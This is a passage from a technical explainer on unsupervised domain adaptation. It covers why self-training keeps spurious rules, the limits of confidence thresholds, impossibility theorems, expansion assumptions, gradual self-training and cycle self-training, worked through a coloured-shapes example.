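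Penalising large weights can also fail to change which rule the model keeps. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, the solutions that fit the source labels equally well all have the same norm, so the smallest weights that fit both the source labels and the pseudo-labels reproduce whatever the source model predicted on the target. Kumar and colleagues find regularisation essential when the data shift in small steps, but in that setting most pseudo-labels are correct at each step.

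Data augmentation trains the student to give the same answer for altered copies of an input. If the engineer randomly recolours all the shapes in both datasets, colour no longer predicts the label. Half the target circles still have the wrong pseudo-label, but all the source circles have the right one. If the two datasets have equal weight, 75 per cent of the weight on circles is on the correct label, and the same is true of squares, so the student learns the shape rule. Random cropping or flipping would leave the colours unchanged and the colour rule intact. The engineer therefore has to know which feature is spurious. Recolouring would be a poor choice for traffic signs, because their colour is part of their meaning.

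A student that starts from new random weights still learns from the old pseudo-labels. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) reports an experiment on heart scans in which results deteriorated over the rounds even though the network was reinitialised before each one. This suggests that errors accumulated instead of cancelling out. A smaller student may be unable to reproduce a teacher's irregular mistakes, but it can easily reproduce a simple spurious rule.

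A student with better pretrained features can outperform its teacher, though not necessarily by dropping the spurious feature. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study data with a *minority group* in which the usual correlation fails, such as cows in deserts. The group's share is $\eta_\ell$ in the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ in the unlabelled data and $\eta_t$ in the test data. In their regression model, with abundant pseudo-labels, the errors due to the spurious correlation are proportional to

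$$\text{teacher: } \lVert(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student: } \lVert(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\rVert^2 .$$

The vectors $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ describe how far apart the groups are in the teacher's and student's features, and the matrix $\Xi$ measures how similar those features are. In domain adaptation, the unlabelled data come from the distribution the model must work on, so $\eta_u = \eta_t$ and the two expressions are equal. The student then inherits all of the teacher's spurious error and can reduce only the error from noisy labels.

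Liu, Dong and Lei found a similar pattern on four image datasets. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, the student's advantage over it shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. Unlike in underspecification, the teacher's spurious error in their model disappears if the teacher has enough labelled examples relative to the number of features.

They also note that some students need early stopping or explicit regularisation to avoid overfitting to noisy teacher labels. Early stopping works against irregular errors, which take a long time to learn. But simplicity bias means the network probably learns a simple spurious feature first, so a student that stops early may have learned colour but not yet shape.

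Repeated relabelling lets each round build on the last round's improvements, but there may be few of them. In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019), relabelling produced better pseudo-labels than a fixed labelling model did, yet the network was "hardly able to correct its own mistakes". Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the source model has zero loss on the source and the maximum loss on the target, and self-training directly on the target does not reduce the target loss. They also trained a classifier to predict gender from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It had 98 per cent accuracy on other portraits from those years but 75 per cent on portraits from 1969 to 1973, and self-training on the later portraits raised that to only 77 per cent.

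### Persistent errors on VisDA-2017

The gap of 0.26 that Liu and colleagues measured on VisDA-2017, between the class proportions of the pseudo-labels and those of the true labels, limits accuracy to 74 per cent. The proof is short. Let $Y$ be the true label and $\hat Y$ the pseudo-label of a random target example, and let $E$ be the set of classes that are rarer among the pseudo-labels than among the true labels. The shortfalls in $E$ equal the surpluses in the other classes, so the total variation distance is the sum of the shortfalls:

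$$\begin{aligned} d_{\mathrm{TV}} &= \sum_{c\in E}\big[P(Y=c)-P(\hat Y=c)\big] \\ &\le \sum_{c\in E}\big[P(Y=c)-P(Y=c,\hat Y=c)\big] \\ &= \sum_{c\in E}P(Y=c,\hat Y\ne c) \;\le\; P(Y\ne\hat Y). \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat Y=c$ is at least as likely as $Y$ and $\hat Y$ both being $c$. The last holds because the sum counts only some of the errors. The error rate is therefore at least 0.26.

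FixMatch, which combines a confidence threshold with data augmentation, did not close the gap. Liu and colleagues measured the same distance for it, 0.26, and an accuracy of 64.9 per cent, about nine points below the limit. They did not identify a spurious feature behind the missing classes, so these results are evidence of persistent systematic errors but not of any particular wrong rule.

### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

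A model that uses colour alone cannot distinguish a red square from a red circle, so it is equally confident about both. Half of the pseudo-labels that pass the confidence threshold are wrong, wherever the threshold is set.

Confidence is more informative for the model with weights of 0.6 on colour and 0.4 on shape. Its score is 1 for red circles, 0.2 for red squares, -0.2 for blue circles and -1 for blue squares. A threshold between 0.2 and 1 on the score's absolute value removes every wrong pseudo-label and raises pseudo-label accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. But only red circles and blue squares remain, and the source data already contain both. All four source solutions agree on them, so the filtered data provide no new evidence about which rule is right.

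Filtering can still help a student whose pretrained features already favour the right rule. Liu, Dong and Lei retrained their students on the students' most confident pseudo-labelled examples, using a loss more tolerant of label errors. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. All three failures were among the 35 comparisons that most resemble domain adaptation, in which the labelled data were skewed and the unlabelled data were balanced. In that setting, the filter tended to remove minority examples, as the threshold above removes red squares. The filter probably helped by removing examples that the teacher had mislabelled, leaving the student's own features to determine how it classified them.

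Liu and colleagues found that confidence on VisDA-2017 was less informative after the shift but still useful, so a confidence threshold removes a larger share of the wrong pseudo-labels than of the correct ones. However, the threshold cannot restore the four classes that had nearly vanished, because it discards pseudo-labels without changing any.

The outcome depends largely on whether the shift obscures the features a model uses or leaves them clear but misleading. Noise and blur make many features harder to detect, so confidence often falls along with accuracy. *Tent* (2020) uses this connection to adapt a model during testing by minimising entropy. Entropy and loss rose closely together as image corruption became more severe, and minimising entropy also reduced the error rate.

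Other results also support selecting pseudo-labels by confidence. In experiments on graph data under covariate shift, *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (2025) reports that higher confidence thresholds consistently gave more accurate pseudo-labels. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that keeps the error rate among selected machine labels below a chosen limit. The guarantee requires labelled calibration examples from the same distribution as the new data, which are unavailable in unsupervised domain adaptation. In a test on ImageNet photographs with altered brightness, the error rate still changed relatively little, but the method selected a smaller share of the correct labels.

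A spurious feature can be clear in the target domain. *Waterbirds* is a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the land or water background. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that entropy-based adaptation on Waterbirds gave lower accuracy than no adaptation. Low entropy shows that a model is confident in its answer, but not whether it based that answer on the bird or the background.

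Training on confident predictions can also make confidence less informative. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) describes a test of Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. After 50 rounds, the probability that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one was only 0.58. The same comparison using the change in confidence since the start of adaptation gave 0.89, because the model had mostly become less confident in its original answer where that answer was wrong. This signal presumably depends on the examples the model gets right helping to correct its mistakes, which they would not do if they all fitted the spurious rule too.

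A model's confidence can be higher or lower than its accuracy. In *MIRA* (2026), a ResNet-34 adapted with Tent to ImageNet photographs with artificial fog remained overconfident throughout, while an EfficientNet-B0 remained underconfident. The same confidence threshold would therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy in the two networks.

Some recent methods treat uncertain pseudo-labels more carefully but still trust the confident ones. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines models that return a set of possible labels, which should contain the true one with a chosen probability. Treating pseudo-labels as true when setting the size of these sets tends to make them too small. The paper proposes replacing pseudo-labels with random labels where the classifier is uncertain, which enlarges the sets, but it keeps the pseudo-labels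 where the classifier is confident.

Larger models may be better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. But we cannot assume that every modern system's confidence is reliable. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that confidence only weakly predicted correctness for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images.

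Even perfect calibration would not make a model switch from the colour rule to the shape rule. The colour rule is right on half the target examples of each colour, so a calibrated model that used only colour would have a confidence of 0.5 on every target example. Any confidence threshold above 0.5 would then discard every pseudo-label, leaving only the source data, which fit both rules.

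## What must hold for the right rule to be recoverable from unlabelled data?

No amount of unlabelled data can show whether shape or colour determines the label in the earlier example. The class names "circle" and "square" obscure this because they imply that shape determines the label. Suppose a worker sorts the objects into a left and a right bin. In the source data, every red circle is in the left bin and every blue square is in the right one. The target data contain all four combinations of shape and colour in equal numbers, without recorded bins. These data are consistent with the worker sorting by shape or by colour.

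As before, let $s$ be 1 for circles and −1 for squares, and let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Swapping $s$ and $c$ changes neither the source, where $s = c$ for every object, nor the target distribution, where all four combinations are equally common. But if the worker sorted by shape before the swap, the worker sorts by colour after it. A learning method therefore receives the same data in both cases and has no basis for answering differently.

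In both worlds, red circles go left and blue squares go right. Red squares and blue circles, which make up half the target, go into opposite bins in the two worlds, so any answer for one of these objects is wrong in exactly one world. For every classifier $h$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{shape}}(h) + \mathrm{err}_{\text{colour}}(h) \;\geq\; P_T(s \neq c) = \tfrac12 ,$$

where the terms on the left are the target error rates in the two worlds. At least one of them must be 1/4 or more. The two mixed rules from the earlier table, such as "circle" except for blue squares, reach this limit exactly, since each is wrong on a quarter of the target in both worlds. The colour rule is wrong on half the target if the worker sorts by shape and on none of it if the worker sorts by colour. More generally, if two labellings both fit the source and disagree on a fraction $D$ of the target, every method has an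 expected error rate of at least $D/2$ under one of them.

A learner can do better on average if it knows that one world is more likely. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, work out the best possible average error when the learner knows how probable each combination of source, target and labelling rule is. The best learner gives each target input its most probable label, and its error rate is

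$$e^* = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,\max_y\, \rho(y \mid x),$$

where $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given everything the learner has observed. If the two worlds are equally likely, this gives 1/4 for the coloured shapes. If the worker sorts by shape with probability 0.9, it gives 0.05, and the best learner uses the shape rule. The 0.9 has to come from outside the data, because both worlds predict the same observations.

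### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask which assumptions about source and target are enough for a guarantee. They start from an earlier bound, which Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, writes in the following form. For every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$,

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \;\leq\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + d_{\mathcal H} + \lambda_{\mathcal H},$$

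$$d_{\mathcal H} = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal H} \big| P_T(h \neq h') - P_S(h \neq h') \big|, \qquad \lambda_{\mathcal H} = \inf_{h \in \mathcal H}\big[\mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{err}_T(h)\big].$$

The discrepancy $d_{\mathcal H}$ is large if some pair of classifiers in the class disagrees much more often on one distribution than on the other. Estimating it requires no labels. The joint error $\lambda_{\mathcal H}$ is small if a single classifier in the class does well on both distributions, but checking this requires target labels.

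Together, a small discrepancy and a small joint error make learning possible. Many papers also assume covariate shift, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that this assumption cannot replace either of the other two conditions. In both of their theorems, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling function satisfies covariate shift but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

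- **Covariate shift with $\lambda_{\mathcal H} \leq \varepsilon$ is not enough.** The theorem requires a region of the input space on which the sets that classifiers in $\mathcal H$ label 1 are nested inside one another, with more than two different sets. Threshold rules on a line satisfy this.
- **Covariate shift with $d_{\mathcal H} \leq \varepsilon$ is not enough.** Here the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way, must be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Any finite VC dimension is small enough if the input space is infinite.

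The proof for the case of small discrepancy places the source on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, all labelled 0, and the target on the even-numbered points. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both distributions, so any two threshold rules disagree about equally often on each. The covariate shift assumption holds automatically because no input occurs in both. The target labels may all be 0 or all be 1, and a classifier's target errors under these two labellings add up to exactly 1. Any learner must therefore have a target error of at least 1/2 at least half the time under one of the labellings.

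For the coloured shapes, the joint error is zero if $\mathcal H$ contains all four source solutions, because one of them is the true rule. The discrepancy is 1/2, since the colour and shape rules always agree on the source but disagree on half the target. The bound then allows a target error of 1/2, which is the colour rule's error if the worker sorts by shape.

An engineer could restrict $\mathcal H$ to rules that ignore colour. The discrepancy then falls to zero, because circles make up half of both distributions. The joint error is still zero if the worker sorts by shape, but it rises to 1/2 if the worker sorts by colour. We can check that the discrepancy is small using unlabelled data, but only target labels could test whether the worker sorts by shape or colour, and so whether the joint error is small.

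Reweighting the source data, a common correction that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target, does not avoid the problem. Ben-David and colleagues consider inputs between 0 and 1, with threshold rules that predict 1 below some point and 0 above it. With their parameter set to 0.05, the source label is 1 up to 0.85, then 0 up to 0.95, then 1 again. The target lies entirely between 0.95 and 1, where a threshold rule fitted to the whole source predicts 0 and one fitted to the reweighted source predicts 1. Reweighting therefore reduces the target error from 100 per cent to zero if the true target label is 1, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if the true label is 0. Ben-David and colleagues place source and target on alternate grid points between 0.95 and 1, so both cases are consistent with covariate shift and the learner cannot distinguish them.

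### When the source contains a few informative examples

These constructions use target inputs that never occur in the source. If the source did contain some red squares and blue circles, their labels would settle whether the worker sorts by shape or by colour. Ben-David measures this kind of overlap by the *weight ratio* $C$, the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over all inputs that occur in the target. If it is positive and the labelling rule is the same in both distributions, every classifier satisfies

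$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{err}_S(h).$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the source objects are red squares or blue circles, in equal numbers. Each kind has a probability of 0.005 in the source and 0.25 in the target, so $C = 0.02$. The colour rule now has a source error of 1 per cent, so the inequality limits its target error to at most 50 per cent, which is its actual error if shape determines the label. A classifier with a source error below 0.1 per cent must have a target error below 5 per cent. With this much overlap, source accuracy is useful evidence of target accuracy, but the engineer has to measure it very precisely.

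The required sample can still be enormous. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study learners that know a small class of rules containing a perfect one for the target. Their lower bound holds for every finite input space $X$. There is a class with VC dimension 1 such that, for any $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$, no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

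$$n_s + n_t \;<\; \sqrt{\big(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}\, .$$

No algorithm can do this even if covariate shift holds and the weight ratio is at least 1/2. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, $|X| = 2^{784}$, so with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ the bound is nearly $10^{118}$ examples.

A weight ratio of 1/2 means that the target error is at most twice the source error. This guarantees a small target error only if the learner finds a rule with a small source error, and the class it knows need not contain one. If it knows a class of limited complexity that contains a perfect rule for the *source*, it can learn from source labels alone, without any target data.

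Ben-David and Urner also prove that, in some settings, most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs only as many source labels as ordinary learning would require. Unlabelled data can therefore replace many labels, provided the learner already knows a suitable class of rules.

### A quadratic network with two worlds

The same argument applies to the example Liu and colleagues use to prove that standard self-training can fail. Their quadratic network takes $d$ numbers as input and computes a weighted sum of squared linear combinations of them, $f(x) = \theta^\top(\phi^\top x)^{\odot 2}$. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and take the values −1, 0 and 1. Each is non-zero with probability 0.1 on the source and 0.5 on the target, with both signs equally likely. Every other input equals $x_2$ on the source and $x_1$ on the target, up to a random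 sign.

Liu and colleagues assume that the true label is $y = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ in both distributions. On the source, $x_i^2 = x_2^2$ for every $i \geq 3$, so the rule $x_1^2 - x_i^2$ fits the labels perfectly for each $i$ from 2 to $d$. On the target, $x_i^2 = x_1^2$ for every $i \geq 3$, so all but one of these $d-1$ rules predict 0 for every input. Half the target labels are 0, so those rules are wrong on the other half. Standard self-training picks one of the $d-1$ rules at random. For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, its target error is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(d-1)$.

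The observations fit $y = x_1^2 - x_3^2$ just as well. This rule gives the same source labels, because $x_3^2 = x_2^2$ there, and the target inputs do not depend on the labelling rule. If it were the true rule, every target label would be 0, and the rule assumed to be wrong would be correct.

| Learned rule | Source error | Target error if $y = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ | Target error if $y = x_1^2 - x_3^2$ |
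|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| $x_1^2 - x_3^2$ | 0% | 50% | 0% |

With $d = 101$, standard self-training fails 99 per cent of the time in the stipulated world and 1 per cent of the time in the other. Liu and colleagues prove that their method reliably finds $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ from these observations, but any method that does so must be wrong on half the target in the other world. The theorem is correct, but whether self-training has failed depends on which world is the true one, and the observations do not determine that.

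An engineer who expected the class proportions to change as little as possible between source and target would choose the "wrong" rule. On the source, 82 per cent of the labels are 0. On the target, that share is 50 per cent in the stipulated world and 100 per cent in the other, so the total variation distance from the source proportions is 0.32 in the stipulated world and 0.18 in the other. A world in which every target label is 0 may seem contrived, and an engineer who expected a variety of labels could reasonably reject it, but the class proportions do not support that choice.

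### Expansion

Guarantees become possible once an assumption links the unknown target labels to one another or to the source labels. A natural assumption is that similar inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David describes a method that gives each target input the label of its nearest source example. This method has a guarantee under covariate shift if source and target overlap enough and the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. But one term in its error bound shrinks only as $m^{-1/(k+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of source examples and $k$ the number of input dimensions. Halving that term takes $2^{k+1}$ times as many examples, or about $10^{30}$ times as many for inputs with 99 dimensions.

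Wei and colleagues avoid this growth by relying on the network to carry over what it learns to inputs outside the sample. They first define which inputs count as similar. Let $\mathcal B(x)$ contain everything within a small distance $r$ of some augmented copy of $x$. Two inputs are *neighbours* if these sets overlap, and $\mathcal N(V)$ contains all neighbours of members of a set $V$. If $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in class $i$, the class satisfies *$(a,c)$-expansion* when

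$$P_i\big(\mathcal N(V)\big) \;\geq\; \min\{\,c\,P_i(V),\, 1\,\} \qquad \text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \leq a .$$

With $c = 4$, for instance, any small enough part of the class has a neighbourhood at least four times its size. Wei and colleagues also require *separation*, meaning that at most a small fraction $\mu$ of inputs $x$ have a point in $\mathcal B(x)$ with a different true label from $x$.

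An idealised case shows how correct labels spread. Suppose the true rule gives one answer within each neighbourhood, and the student is restricted to rules that also do this. Of these, the student chooses the one that contradicts the fewest pseudo-labels. Suppose also that 10 per cent of bus photographs have a wrong pseudo-label and that $c = 4$.

1. Imagine that the student reproduces the wrong label for half of these photographs, or 5 per cent of all buses.
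2. Their neighbourhood contains at least 20 per cent of all buses. The student has to give neighbours the same answer, so it mislabels all of those as well.
3. At least 15 per cent of all buses therefore have a correct pseudo-label that the student contradicts. In return, it agrees with wrong pseudo-labels on only 5 per cent.
4. The true rule contradicts fewer pseudo-labels, so the student would not have chosen this one.

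In general, if the student keeps a set of mistakes of size $P_i(V)$, it must contradict correct pseudo-labels on a set at least $c - 1$ times as large. If $c$ exceeds 2 and wrong pseudo-labels are a minority in every class, the student makes no mistakes. Wei and colleagues prove their guarantee under weaker conditions, where the neural network is only approximately consistent and the classes are only approximately separate. The number of unlabelled examples the guarantee requires grows polynomially with quantities such as the network's sensitivity to its input, not exponentially with the dimension.

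If expansion holds with $a = 1/2$ and $c > 1$, a classifier can group inputs by their true class with high accuracy without any pseudo-labels, as long as it is consistent across neighbours and uses every class often enough. Source labels are then needed only to determine which class name belongs to each group.

The expansion assumption is hard to test because it concerns the whole distribution, and the photographs in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore examined images from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. They searched all the images it could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 generated pictures were much further away. This makes expansion plausible within a class of generated images, but the test did not involve a domain shift.

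### The choice of neighbourhood

For the coloured shapes, the definition of a neighbour determines which rule the theory supports. If only nearly identical pictures are neighbours, the blue circles have no neighbours among the red ones. Blue circles make up half of all circles in the target, and their neighbourhood is no larger than the group itself, so expansion fails. An engineer can connect blue circles with red circles by adding recoloured copies to the augmentations, or connect red circles with red squares by adding copies with a different shape.

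| Pictures that count as neighbours | If the worker sorts by shape | If the worker sorts by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical ones | Each class falls into two unconnected halves | Each class falls into two unconnected halves |
| Recoloured copies | Classes are connected and separate | Every neighbourhood mixes the classes |
| Copies with a different shape | Every neighbourhood mixes the classes | Classes are connected and separate |

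Recolouring therefore satisfies the assumptions in one world and violates them in the other, where $\mu = 1$. The unlabelled pictures are identical in both worlds, so the engineer cannot use them to choose the augmentation. The theorem relies on the knowledge that colour is irrelevant, which the engineer supplies through the set of augmentations before training begins.

Stronger augmentation involves a trade-off when the right features are only partly known. It enlarges the neighbourhoods, which increases $c$ and helps correct labels spread. But it may also alter an input enough to change its correct label, which increases $\mu$.

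Even the right neighbourhood does not help if too many pseudo-labels are wrong. The colour rule mislabels half of the circles in the target, so a student that gives all circles the same label fits their pseudo-labels equally well with either label. In the earlier example with recolouring, the correct source labels broke this tie. A proof by Chen and colleagues has a similar requirement. For linear classifiers with a bell-shaped spurious feature, they show that entropy minimisation on the target makes the model stop using that feature, provided the source model is already accurate enough there.

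One version of expansion, *$(q,\epsilon)$-constant expansion*, includes this help from the source. Liu and colleagues adopt it from Wei and colleagues and from *A theory of label propagation for subpopulation shift* by Cai, Gao, Lee and Lei (2021), and use it to prove a bound for their cycle method. The condition applies to an equal mixture of each class's source and target inputs. It requires every set $A$ whose probability $P(A)$ under this mixture is between $q$ and 1/2 to have neighbours outside itself with total probability greater than $\min\{\epsilon, P(A)\}$.

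If a student is right on every source example and gives neighbours the same label, its mistakes all lie in the target half of the mixture. These mistakes have no neighbours outside the set of mistakes, because the student would have mislabelled those too. The condition limits the probability of such a set to at most $q$ under the mixture, so the student mislabels at most a fraction $2q$ of the class's target inputs. True labels spread from the source into the target through neighbours that the two distributions share. For the coloured shapes, recoloured copies of the red source circles connect them to the blue circles. Without recolouring, the blue circles violate the condition for small $q$, because they make up a quarter of the mixture and have no neighbours outside their group.

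### Gradual shift

Augmentation connects source and target through artificial examples, and in some applications real data can do the same. Sensors age slowly, and clothing and hair styles change over years, so an engineer may be able to collect unlabelled data from the stages in between. In *gradual self-training*, the model labels the data from the next stage, retrains on those pseudo-labels, and moves on to the one after.

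Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models whose weight vector has a norm of at most $R$. They use the *ramp loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the absolute score of a correct answer rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for higher scores. They measure the shift from one stage to the next by $\rho$, the greatest distance any input must move to turn the first stage into the second when each class is moved separately. The share of each class must stay the same across stages.

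Suppose that model $\theta$ has loss $L(\theta, P)$ on one stage and that self-training on $n$ unlabelled examples from the next stage $Q$ produces $\theta'$. If $\rho < 1/R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\theta', Q) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta, P) \;+\; \alpha^* \;+\; \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any permitted model has on $Q$, and $B$ bounds the typical size of the inputs. The proof depends on the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. A model with weights of norm at most $R$ can have zero loss only if every example is at least $1/R$ from the boundary. If each example then moves by less than $1/R$, it stays on the correct side, so the old model gives it the right pseudo-label. Retraining restores the margin before the next step.

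The coloured shapes show why small steps can succeed where one large step fails. Suppose the worker sorts by shape, and half the circles gradually turn from red to blue while half the squares turn from blue to red. The colour value of the changing circles goes from 1 to −1 in four steps of 0.5, and the changing squares always have the opposite value. The model starts with the pure colour rule. After each step, it takes the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its pseudo-label.

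| Colour of the changing circles | Their score before retraining | Colour weight after retraining | Shape weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | – | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 (target) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The changing circles keep a positive score at every stage, so all their pseudo-labels are correct. When they begin to lose red colour, the model can keep its margin only by also using shape, and after two steps it uses shape alone. A model that went directly from the first stage to the last would label the blue circles "square" and keep the colour rule.

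Regularisation makes the model change. At the first step, the colour rule still classifies everything correctly, but it gives the changing circles a score of only 0.5. If the weights could grow without limit, the model could double its colour weight and reach zero loss without using shape, but two steps later it would misclassify the same circles. Limiting the norm to 1 prevents the model from doubling the weight.

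Gradual self-training on school portraits, working through the photographs from 1935 to 1969, reached 84 per cent accuracy on the latest ones. Self-training directly on the latest photographs reached 77 per cent, as did the gradual method without regularisation. On handwritten digits that rotated step by step, removing regularisation reduced accuracy from 88 to 46 per cent. More unlabelled examples did not close the gap between training with and without regularisation, whereas in ordinary supervised learning regularisation matters less as the data grow.

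The intermediate stages contain information that the source and target lack. If the worker sorted by colour and the shapes changed instead, the learner would see red objects halfway between circles and squares, not purple circles. This helps only if each object keeps its label while its appearance changes, because purple circles are also compatible with a worker who sorts by colour and switches the bin when red gives way to blue. Under that rule, the objects in the "red" bin would suddenly change from circles to squares, a large jump for the class as a whole that the theorem's assumptions rule out. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that each class changes gradually, because they can show only that the inputs do.

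Not every gradual sequence helps. An engineer could start with source images and replace a few more of them with target images at each stage. For the coloured shapes, even the first red squares would already be far from every square in the source, so the colour rule would mislabel them however few there were. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of mixing and found that gradual self-training did not improve accuracy.

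### How quickly errors accumulate

Errors can multiply even when every step is small. Let $\beta = 2/(1-\rho R)$, and let $\eta_n$ be the last term of the theorem, which shrinks as $n$ grows, with $\delta/T$ in place of $\delta$. Applying the theorem $T$ times gives

$$L(\theta_T, P_T) \;\leq\; (\alpha_0 + \eta_n)\,\beta^{\,T+1},$$

where $\alpha_0$ bounds the source model's loss and is at least as large as $\alpha^*$ at every stage. If each step is half the margin, $\beta = 4$. With unlimited data and an initial loss of 0.001, the bound is about 0.26 after three steps and exceeds 1 after four, at which point it provides no information. The coloured shapes escape this growth because their initial loss is zero.

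The loss can actually grow at this rate. Kumar and colleagues construct sequences of $2T$ stages, satisfying all the assumptions, in which the loss rises to at least $\min(0.5,\ \tfrac12\, 2^T \alpha_0)$ even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 0.001, the loss reaches 0.5 within 20 stages. They conclude that guaranteeing slower growth would require stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they doubt that a different algorithm would be enough. Under one stronger assumption, that each class has a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions, gradual self-training with unlimited data ends with the optimal classifier for the target, provided the first model is nearly optimal.

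Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues change both the algorithm and the assumptions in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (AISTATS 2026). In each round, their method accepts only a chosen percentage of the pseudo-labels, taking the most confident first. Their bound has one term for rejected inputs and another for the error rate among accepted pseudo-labels. A stricter cut-off increases the first term but can reduce the second. Under conditions they describe as mild, both terms accumulate only logarithmically, although the bound also contains terms for the domain shift, the sample size and regularisation.

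This is consistent with the exponential example, because Heidarizadeh and colleagues control the pseudo-label error by assuming either that confidence is calibrated or that few inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Those conditions are more plausible when the step is small and the model is less confident on difficult inputs. A source model that is confidently wrong because of its colour rule would violate the calibration assumption.

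Heidarizadeh and colleagues also test sequences with artificial intermediate data, which they generate by *optimal transport*. This method pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. For the coloured shapes, the result would depend on how the engineer measures difference. If changing an object's colour counts as a smaller difference than changing its shape, red circles turn into blue circles and the sequence leads to the shape rule. If changing the shape counts as the smaller difference, red circles turn into red squares and the sequence leads to the colour rule.

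## Which methods avoid the wrong rule, and what does each one assume?

Like optimal transport, the other remedies need information to make up for the missing target labels. Some get it by checking against the source or using structure in the unlabelled data. Others need a few target labels or need to know the class proportions in advance.

### Cycle self-training

The *cycle self-training* of Liu and colleagues tests pseudo-labels by training a classifier on them and checking it on the source data, where the true labels are known. The classifier should work there if the pseudo-labels are good, but not if they are bad. Researchers had already used this test, called *reverse validation*, to choose between finished models. Liu and colleagues made it part of training.

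The network has a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a *head*, a linear classifier that takes those numbers as input. Training repeats four steps.

1. The source head $\theta_s$ predicts a class for each target input in a batch, and its top class becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The procedure fits a new target head $\hat\theta_t(\phi)$ to those pseudo-labels alone, using the same features.
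3. It applies the target head to source inputs and compares the predictions with the true labels.
4. It adjusts $\phi$ and $\theta_s$ to reduce

$$L_S(\theta_s, \phi) + L_S\big(\hat\theta_t(\phi), \phi\big),$$

where $L_S$ is the average loss on the source labels. The first term is ordinary training on the source, and the second is the *cycle loss*. In step 2 the procedure uses squared error, because the best linear head then has an explicit formula that gradient descent can differentiate. A top class has no useful gradient, so step 4 cannot correct the pseudo-labels directly. It changes the features, and the pseudo-labels may change as a result in the next round.

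### Why the check works for the quadratic network

Training the quadratic network on the source finds one of the rules $x_1^2 - x_l^2$, with $l$ between 2 and $d$. Only the rule with $l = 2$ is right on the target under the stipulated labels. Up to a constant factor, the network's features are $x_1^2$ and $x_l^2$, and the source head gives them weights of 1 and −1.

Suppose training found $l = 3$. On the target, $x_3^2 = x_1^2$, so the two features are always equal and every pseudo-label is 0. Any head with weights $(a, -a)$ fits these pseudo-labels, and the minimum-norm solution is $(0, 0)$. That head also predicts 0 for every source input, so its squared loss on the source is

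$$\mathbb{E}_S[y^2] = P_S(y \neq 0) = 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18 .$$

The theorem concerns a version of the method that requires zero cycle loss, which excludes this rule. The same calculation excludes every other $l$ above 2.

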